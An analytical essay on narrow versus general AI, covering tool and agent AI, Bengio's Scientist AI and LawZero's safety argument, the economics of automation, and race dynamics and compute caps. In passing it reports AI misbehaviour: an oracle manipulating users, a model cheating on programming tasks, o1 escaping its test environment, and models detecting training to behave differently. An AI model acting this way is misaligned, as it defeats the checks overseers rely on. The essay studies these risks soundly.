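Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI is close to a genie. Oracles and tools both leave the action to people, but an oracle may have a goal, such as giving accurate answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, summarizes Bostrom's view that people could confine an oracle fairly easily and check some of its answers with little effort. In that summary, Bostrom also worried that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

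A tool without goals avoids that problem, but a powerful search can still find solutions nobody intended. Bostrom described an experiment that used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program only kept and varied the designs that scored best, and one of them turned out to be a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

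### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build Scientist AI, an adviser with general intelligence but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Narrow AI limits intelligence to one domain. Scientist AI would instead have no goals and very few affordances, since it could only estimate probabilities.

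The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In simplified form, with $D$ for the data, $T$ for a theory, $\ell(T)$ for the theory's length in bits, $X$ for a question and $Y$ for a possible answer,

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)} \qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

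The first formula gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. The second averages the predictions of all the theories using those weights. Suppose two theories of equal length fit the data equally well, and one gives a new pesticide a 1% chance of wiping out local bees while the other gives 41%. The system should report 21%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, so it could confidently report 1%.

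No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on fairly short theories in particular domains.

Scientist AI is also meant to explain human writing without imitating it. An ordinary language model that reads "garlic cures flu" learns that people write such things. The data for Scientist AI would record who made the claim and when, and would treat "garlic cures flu" as a separate statement whose truth the system must estimate. The system could likewise learn that people lie to protect themselves without learning to do so.

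Predictions can still affect the world. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the system gives a 5% chance, the bank may survive. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system free to choose between them could decide whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the choice, but the answer may be wrong for the real world, where people do see it.

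"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes using Scientist AI to help with research, to check the actions of other AI systems, and to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. In research, it could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would decide which to run. Developers could also distil narrow specialists from it, so a broad adviser and narrow products could work together.

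### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design (LawZero, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), its main technical publication of 2026, presents a formal safety argument. The argument depends on "consequence invariance", meaning that training never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. The system may learn that a flood warning will cause panic, but training must not favour versions whose warnings cause less panic. Developers train the system on a fixed dataset. They may add the observed effects of its answers to a later dataset, but only as ordinary facts for it to explain.

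Separate software decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of a harmful event $H$ if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, then calculates

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. The software withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen limit. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% gives about 0.7, while an increase from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 gives about 4.6. The test therefore reacts strongly when a small risk becomes many times larger.

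This safeguard fails if the predictor underestimates harm, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They count a predictor as dangerous if it would raise the risk of $H$ above a set limit even with the safeguard in place. Their main result is

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If we sorted randomly initialised predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

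$R_{\text{shell}}$ may be small because a harm such as escape from human control would require many false answers that fit together. If it required 100 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all of them occurring would be $10^{-100}$. But a network's errors may not be independent. One mistake, such as treating a certain kind of computer command as always harmless, could cause all 100 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect that such linked errors will be rare and that training will not favour them.

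The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but could not prove on their own that it is low enough. Random networks that predict as well as a trained one are also far too rare to sample. The result is therefore best read as a precise list of what would have to be true, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test parts of it.

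LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The technical paper also gives requirements for turning raw text into suitable data, but no finished method.

LawZero's *Research* page lists two related works. One is an overview that describes a creative component that generates ideas and a neutral one that judges them. The other is an experiment, which found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently then. None of these publications presents a working Scientist AI, and LawZero is already researching how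 to extend the design to agents.

### Why tools might become agents

Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools at both acting and thinking. The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. Suppose an AI drafts a plan in an hour and a person takes another hour to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes just over an hour with the check, compared with 36 seconds without it.

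People may also stop contributing much to the work. In chess played by teams of people and programs, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess has a clear winner, so players could see when the human had become a burden. But a company that removes the person from a job that is harder to measure may not find out what that person was preventing. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour after faulty software began placing orders by itself.

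Gwern also argues that acting can help a system think, because an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that checks results as they arrive, for example, may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Gwern adds that an agent can choose only to answer, so it should do at least as well as any tool, and better where actions help. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

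Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly, counting a network's ability to focus on certain parts of its input, which happens entirely inside the computation. A system can choose which paragraph of a contract to study without having any goal in the world. Running experiments does affect the world, but Scientist AI could recommend them and leave people to approve and run them. This would slow research down. If 1,000 experiments each depend on the one before, and each waits a day for approval, the waiting alone takes nearly three years.

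Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose a company asks a tool for the cheapest way to keep its servers running overnight. The company could hire three engineers or let the AI restart the servers itself. The second plan may well be cheaper, and it turns the tool into an agent. Armstrong argues that the same will be true of many goals, because a capable AI is one of the most useful resources its owner has. The plan could also be less direct, such as having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

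One commenter objected that a tool with a finite task would finish and stop. Armstrong replied that a system can stop after suggesting a plan and the plan can still make it an agent. That seems right, but only if the system is searching for the best plan of any kind and someone carries the plan out. A request for the probability that a drug works involves no such plan, and the company's directors can refuse a plan that requires handing over their servers. A complicated plan that creates an agent as a side effect would be harder to refuse, because the directors might not notice that effect.

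### Barak's reply and the growth of reinforcement learning

In a 2023 reply to Gwern, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict static data. A system that learns by acting has to wait for results, while text already exists in enormous quantities. Barak called the pretrained model an "intelligence forklift" that accounts for 99.9% of the computing power, with a thin layer on top to make it a chatbot or an agent.

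That layer has since become much thicker. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised a pretrained model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. In July xAI said it had used reinforcement learning on Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. So 99.9% is no longer a safe estimate. Shares of computing power are also a poor measure of what matters for safety, since a small amount of further training can change what a model does with its knowledge.

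These results support Gwern's view that reinforcement learning makes systems more capable. They give less support to the claim that systems must act in the world to become more intelligent, because DeepSeek's model only answered set problems. The pretrained model supplied the knowledge that made this training work, as Barak would expect. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning while still building an adviser. But training on set problems is not automatically safe, as shown by the Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks.

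Developers have trained agents anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users and investors. It also argues that training on harder problems tends to make models take more initiative, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. By 2026 OpenAI could set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Gwern was right that agents would spread. Armstrong's conclusion has also come true, though more simply than he described, because people turned question-answering models into agents without needing a model to propose it.

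### What people can still do with a general adviser

If Scientist AI works as intended, it won't pursue goals of its own, which removes one cause of loss of control. Its broad knowledge would still help it warn people about side effects, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use the system to design a biological weapon or write propaganda for particular voters. Its safeguard would have to recognise dangerous requests one at a time, including those that look like ordinary research.

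Limiting a general system's output to probabilities doesn't prevent people from using it to manipulate others. A campaign could write 50 messages and ask how likely each is to make a certain voter stay home. Even if every answer were honest, the campaign would still have a powerful means of manipulation. The system may also influence people more than its accuracy justifies, because those who find it reliable on easy questions may stop checking its answers to hard ones.

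Users can also build an agent out of the answers. A short program could list 20 possible actions, ask which is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues warn of this and note that plans for reaching a goal can bring back dangerous subgoals, such as acquiring more power, even if the predictor has no goals of its own. Their safeguard could block harmful steps, but only while the system's operators keep it on. Theft of Scientist AI's weights would also be more dangerous than theft of a storm-forecasting model's, because the thief could leave out the safeguard and have most of what an agent needs.

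## How much economic value depends on generality

A developer who leaves an ability out of an AI system, or stops a general system from using it, gives up the useful work the system could have done with it. How much that loss matters depends on who would have gained from the work. Developers want sales, the economy as a whole gains from higher output, and workers depend on their wages, so the same system can be very valuable to its developer and bad for the people whose work it does.

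### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a project manager who thinks up ideas, gathers comments from colleagues, prepares presentations and approves time sheets. AI can take over the time sheets and still leave the manager with most of the job.

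If a job takes ten hours and AI removes nine of them, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however fast and cheap the AI is, because the worker still has to do the last hour of work.

The gain from automating an hour of a job depends on how many hours of human work are left. Cutting the job from ten hours to nine raises output per worker by 11%, and cutting it from two hours to one doubles it. Once the last hour is automated, the worker's time no longer limits output. The tasks that are hardest to automate can therefore be the most valuable to automate, because they are the last ones left.

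This favours general systems if the last hour is varied mental work that nobody has built a specialised system for, but it may not be. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a software developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review it. Broader knowledge would help with the review but perhaps not with the meetings. It would help even less if the last hour were physical work or a signature that the law requires from a person.

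### When one general model costs less than many specialists

For a developer, much of the appeal of generality is that one expensive model can serve many customers. Suppose a general model costs $2 billion to build and $1 million to adapt to each use, while each specialist costs $50 million. These figures are invented for illustration. With $n$ uses and costs in millions of dollars, the general model is cheaper when

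$$2{,}000 + n < 50n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{2{,}000}{49} \approx 40.8$$

The general model is therefore cheaper for 41 or more uses. If a specialist cost only $5 million, the general model would need just over 500 uses to be cheaper.

The US government's O*NET database divides the country's occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks. At these prices, building a specialist for every task would cost about $950 billion, while building one general model and adapting it to all of them would cost $21 billion. Nobody would build most of the specialists, because many of the tasks are physical and many others would never earn back the $50 million a specialist costs. But a developer who already has a general model can profitably serve a task worth $2 million a year, so part of the value of generality comes from markets too small to justify a specialist.

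A specialist model can be cheaper for a task that comes up very often, because running costs then matter more than building costs. Suppose sorting a message costs 1 cent with a general model and a twentieth of a cent with a small specialist. If the specialist costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 10.5 million messages. A large bank might receive that many in a few months, but a village clinic never will. This is the best commercial argument for small models, and it applies to much routine office work. It doesn't always count against building general models, because developers often make the small model by fine-tuning or distilling a larger one.

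### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of what AI will add to the economy comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, works out the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula is short:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

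Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value, and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6%. He estimated the saving by averaging experiments with writers and customer service staff, in which AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying the share by the saving gives roughly 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this figure to about 0.55% because the experiments had studied fairly easy tasks and AI would probably save less on hard ones.

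Daron Acemoglu first circulated his estimate of 0.55% in 2024 and stood by it two years later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports the same figure, along with a rise in GDP of 1% to 1.5%.

Critics dispute the inputs and scope of Acemoglu's estimate. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's figure of less than 0.1. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts more occupations as affected. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate leaves out AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth even if AI only led more fields to rely on computing power. In a commentary for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu conceded that models might soon do far more than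 4.6% of tasks or transform science, but thought neither was likely.

The formula works well for small changes, so the dispute is mostly about the 4.6%. That figure comes from research on 2023 models, and AI can now do much more. Yet Acemoglu was estimating what companies would find profitable to automate within ten years, and better models alone don't determine how quickly companies will use them.

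People who favour general AI can also draw on Acemoglu's reasoning. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. If he is right about the requirement, stopping at narrow systems would mean giving up the largest gains.

### Weak links

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, but tasks often depend on one another. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one badly done step can ruin everything else. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and caused the destruction of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

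*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a single job. The quality of the result is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. Suppose a worker has four tasks and a machine takes over one. The worker can now spend a third more time on each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, their combined contribution grows by a factor of $(4/3)^3$, or about 2.4. The job as a whole then improves as long as the machine does its task more than about 42% as well as the worker did.

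In Imas's account of the model, the worker has $h$ hours and productivity $a$, and the company automates $k$ of $n$ tasks with machines of quality $\theta$. Output rises if

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

The fraction $ah/n$ is the quality of the worker's original output on each task. The rest of the formula gives the share of that quality the machine must reach, which is 42% when the company automates one task out of four. The assumption that quality keeps rising with the time spent on a task is generous, since a surgeon who takes a third longer over an operation does not do it a third better.

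Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may do best to automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. In *Chaining Tasks*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that in real work, people tend to use AI for runs of adjacent steps and use it less in jobs where the steps AI can do are scattered. This is presumably because a person has to spend time preparing the input and checking the output at every handover. A general system has an advantage here because it can carry on from one kind of step to the next. Linked specialist systems could do the same, but only if someone has built one for every step in the run.

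Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend the idea to the whole economy. Suppose AI makes one part of the economy's work unlimited and free. Let $s$ be that part's share of GDP, and let $\sigma$ measure how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. For $\sigma$ below 1, output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

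Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of $\sigma$ is 0.3. The table applies the formula to different amounts of automation.

| Work that becomes unlimited and free | Share of GDP | Rise in output, $\sigma = 0.3$ | Rise in output, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% |
| All cognitive work, taken as half of labour | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 261% | 1,900% |

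Jones and Tonetti put the figure at 18% rather than 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones also gets 19% in a newer article, for AI that replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

The gains are small at first because unlimited software is of little use to someone who needs a roof repaired. They rise faster than the share of work automated. Cognitive work as a whole is about 17 times as large a part of GDP as software, but automating it produces about 22 times the gain when $\sigma$ is 0.3. Automating many kinds of work together is therefore worth more than the sum of the gains from automating each alone, though physical work would still limit output even if a system did all cognitive work. The results depend heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more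 than triple output.

Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in history. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. With a lower value of $\sigma$, the loss would have been 57%. The paper is preliminary, and its figures for how quickly companies automated tasks come from asking ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

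If the estimate is roughly right, most growth came from using machines for more kinds of work. But each machine was narrow, like the combine harvester or the welding robot, and it took thousands of such inventions to cover so many kinds of work. This history therefore supports broad automation, but it isn't evidence that any single machine has to be broad. The case for a general system depends on whether it can automate the remaining tasks more cheaply or sooner than new specialized machines can.

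Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as in the past, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines can do every task. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), considers even the faster scenario too slow. Growth in that scenario is 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation will come sooner and the remaining weak links will mostly be things other than human labour. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

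Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Large economic gains require AI to do nearly everything well, while an attack on the financial system may need only skill with software.

### Research and ordinary work

The case for narrow AI is stronger if a few kinds of work matter far more than the rest. For example, if most of AI's value came from scientific research, a handful of excellent research tools might capture it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute that premise about research in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

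Erdil and Barnett start with growth in US output per hour of work, which averaged about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development accounts for 0.2 percentage points of this in official statistics, and they add about another 0.2 for public research and wider benefits, which brings research's share to about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from factors such as better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. On this view, ordinary work is the most valuable thing to automate because it is what people currently pay the most for.

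They also argue that research itself requires broad abilities. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other four included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. By the time AI can do all of that, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs as well.

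The second argument is stronger than the first. Research may have contributed only a fifth of growth partly because good researchers are scarce and expensive, and AI could change that. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the data may understate the benefits of research, but reply that even if research explained all productivity growth, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as the same increase in labour. The AI proofs of 2026 don't refute them either, because mathematics, unusually, needs almost nothing except abstract reasoning.

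Ordinary work also attracts developers because they can charge for every hour that an office assistant saves. A company that pays for research keeps only part of the benefits of a discovery, because the rest spread to competitors and the public. Society may therefore value a specialised research tool more than its developer does, which is a reason for governments or charities to pay for such tools.

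### Whole projects on the Remote Labor Index

Most tests of AI measure separate skills, but customers pay for finished products. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including video games, data analysis, and designs for products and buildings. The researchers bought most of the projects from professionals on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Each included a brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken more than 100 hours.

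An agent received the brief and the files and had to deliver the finished work. Three people then compared it with the professional's version and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper work. The agents' failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes and drawings of a house whose design changed from one angle to the next. Agents did best at sound editing, simple images, written reports and interactive charts.

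Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Part of the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% probably comes from gains on each step compounding over the whole task. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, the success rate per step only has to rise from 69% to 92% to produce that jump.

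The result is good evidence that a general system can do varied work from start to finish. Generality should be most valuable for this kind of work, since few buyers could justify building a specialised system for a $200 project. But nobody entered a set of narrow systems for comparison, so the index can't show that generality was necessary. Some projects, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, suit a specialised tool very well.

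The score also overstates how much remote work AI can take over. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking with the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Such tasks probably make up part of the last hour of many jobs. And a client who hires an agent that fails on 59% of projects has to check every delivery, which may require some of the expertise the client hoped to avoid paying for.

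### What people could get from narrow tools

Aguirre claims that AI tools can provide almost everything people want, though cures would come more slowly. He expects tools to remain an enormous industry, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised instead of simply larger. In Keep The Future Human, he argues that the delay is worth accepting because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do so safely, if it turns out to have some great benefit that tools can't provide. "Almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards then, but a disaster caused by rushing might be impossible to undo.

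That "almost" leaves out everyone who dies of a disease that AGI would have cured in time, which may be a large omission. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to human welfare than AI's whole effect on economic growth, and gives the hypothetical example of research that adds several decades of healthy life. Whether waiting is worth it depends on how likely a disaster is and how much sooner AGI would produce the cures. The tools Aguirre defends also include general oracles, as well as narrow AI.

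Drug discovery gives some idea of how long the delay might be. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose a protein to target and design a molecule that blocks it, and had a candidate ready for preclinical tests in about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo breathed out 20 less. The groups were too small to prove that the drug works.

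On September 9, 2026, the first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial received the drug. In its announcement, Insilico Medicine calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

Human trials began around the start of 2022, so they will have taken roughly eight years, several times as long as the discovery. A more general AI could not have made patients' lungs respond any sooner. When trials cause most of the delay, forgoing general AI, as Aguirre proposes, gives up less than it first appears. However, most drugs that enter human trials fail. A system with a broad understanding of biology might choose better targets and avoid some of those failures, which would save more time than designing molecules faster.

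Slow adoption also reduces what the world would lose by waiting for more general AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to use them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades, as the effects of earlier technologies such as electricity did. If companies need ten years to reorganise around the AI they already have, a more general model will add little in the meantime.

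Generality could shorten product development, since a general model may need only new instructions, but it does much less to change a hospital's procedures or a country's laws. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are evidence that AI's capabilities are improving rapidly, but they don't measure how widely people use it.

### What happens to workers

Some people favour narrower AI because it leaves work for people to do. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise a worker's income because the remaining tasks become more valuable. A worker who does the last hour of a ten-hour job can also bargain for higher pay, since the job can't be finished without that hour. If AI does all ten hours, the worker loses both the income and the bargaining power.

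Higher productivity doesn't always mean more jobs, even when wages rise. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day but customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs just one worker. But if lower prices lead customers to buy far more calculators, the firm may hire more workers.

Narrow AI can also eliminate a whole job if the job is narrow. About three million Americans drive trucks, and on long routes most of the work is driving, so a system that only drives could replace many of them. A management consultant who analyses data, advises clients and coordinates a team is harder to replace with any one narrow system. Imas adds that companies have more reason to automate the last remaining task in a job than one task of twenty, because only then can they stop paying the wage. A commenter on the essay concluded that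 professionals may become more and more valuable until they are suddenly not needed.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that companies may automate more than is good for the economy, because the tasks they most want to automate are those where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a task pays $40 an hour, the worker could earn $25 in another job, and a machine does the task for $35. The company saves $5 an hour and the worker loses $15. The economy is $10 an hour worse off, because it spends $35 on a machine to free labour worth $25. A product can therefore be profitable to build and to buy while making the economy poorer.

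Acemoglu wants developers to aim for AI that lets workers do things they could not do before. He calls selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition", in remarks quoted by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *MIT Technology Review AI agents are not your coworkers*. AI doesn't have to be narrow to help workers in this way. A general adviser could help a nurse with work that used to need a doctor, while a narrow robot could replace a warehouse worker.

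Generality probably matters most for workers after they lose a job. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those workers could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. An AI with general cognitive skills might learn the new work too, perhaps sooner than they could. Narrow systems leave displaced workers more jobs to move into, though the change may still be painful. Aguirre expects that AI agents would fully take over far fewer jobs without AGI, but he still thinks huge displacement is likely over a period of years and that some form of universal income or assets will probably be necessary.

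## Whether developers would stop at narrow systems

A company that builds only narrow systems can't make its rivals do the same. If general systems earn more money or win wars, each developer or state may have a reason to build one, even if narrow systems would be safer for everyone. Suleyman, who wants Microsoft to favour domain-specific systems, admits there is a "collective action problem", because less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks solving it will take coordination among companies and governments.

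### A game with two developers

Suppose companies A and B each choose between building a narrow system and a general one. The table gives A's payoffs on an invented scale, and B's follow the same pattern. In one column, general systems are harmless, and in the other, if either company builds one, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that takes 20 points from each company, an average loss of 4 points.

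| A builds | B builds | A's payoff if general systems are harmless | A's payoff with a 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 3 | 3 |
| General | Narrow | 5 | 1 |
| Narrow | General | 0 | −4 |
| General | General | 1 | −3 |

If general systems are harmless to the companies, A does better by building one, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by staying narrow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay narrow won't hold unless someone enforces it, because each company gains by breaking it.

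With the 20% risk, A's best choice depends on B. If B stays narrow, A should too, since 3 is better than 1. If B builds a general system, A loses slightly less by building one as well. This is a coordination game, in which both companies will stay narrow if each is confident that the other will, so reliable inspection might be enough to keep them there. With these payoffs, it becomes a coordination game when the risk passes 10%, because $5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 3$, which is what A gets if both stay narrow.

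The table assumes that a second general system adds no risk. If each project has an independent 20% chance of disaster, the total risk from two projects is 36%, and A's payoff from building a general system alongside B falls to about −6. A should then stay narrow even if B doesn't.

But a company may not count the whole loss, since most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. If A expects to bear only a quarter of the 20 points, its four payoffs become 3, 4, −1 and 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A law that makes companies pay for more of the harm they cause could therefore change what they have an incentive to build.

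### Tegmark's case against a race

States face a similar choice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly, securing its chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would give countries that support it a share of the benefits of AI.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also worked on the pruning experiments, replies that this would virtually guarantee that China races too and that both sides neglect safety. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects developers to build it before anyone knows how to control it.

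If Tegmark is right, a country has nothing to gain by building AGI, whether or not it trusts its rivals. His plan therefore begins with national rules that each country adopts for its own sake. Companies could sell any AI tool that met safety standards, as they now sell approved drugs. They could sell AGI only after giving a quantitative guarantee that people can control it. Tegmark bases this requirement on the limits for jet engines and nuclear reactors, which he gives as a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. The United States and China could later harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

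Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. A general system could meet that definition, so he argues more for controllable AI than for narrow AI.

According to Tegmark, supporters of Amodei's strategy agree that people could lose control of AGI but predict that they themselves will not. A commenter on his post raised another point of disagreement, whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a rival's victory that much would assign A a payoff far below 0 for staying narrow while B builds. If that payoff were −10, A would do better by joining the race, even with two independent 20% risks, because its expected payoff would be about −6 instead of −14. Two governments could therefore agree about the technical danger and still choose opposite policies.

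### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre thinks competition makes it very hard for any one party to stop short of AGI. In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that governments stop companies from building it and agree with one another not to build it themselves, starting with the United States and China. He calls this closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence.

The plan relies on limiting computation, because advanced chips are harder to copy than software. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Chips can also carry security features that would let a regulator find out roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. If the reply takes a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip could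 also stop working unless the regulator kept renewing its licence.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Aguirre would begin with a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP on all the computation behind any AI output, including training, and a cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second on running a system. Developers would have to report training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, the total for a distilled model includes the training of its teacher. This would prevent developers from evading the cap by distilling a huge model into a small one, but it would also rule out a harmless specialist model made the same way.

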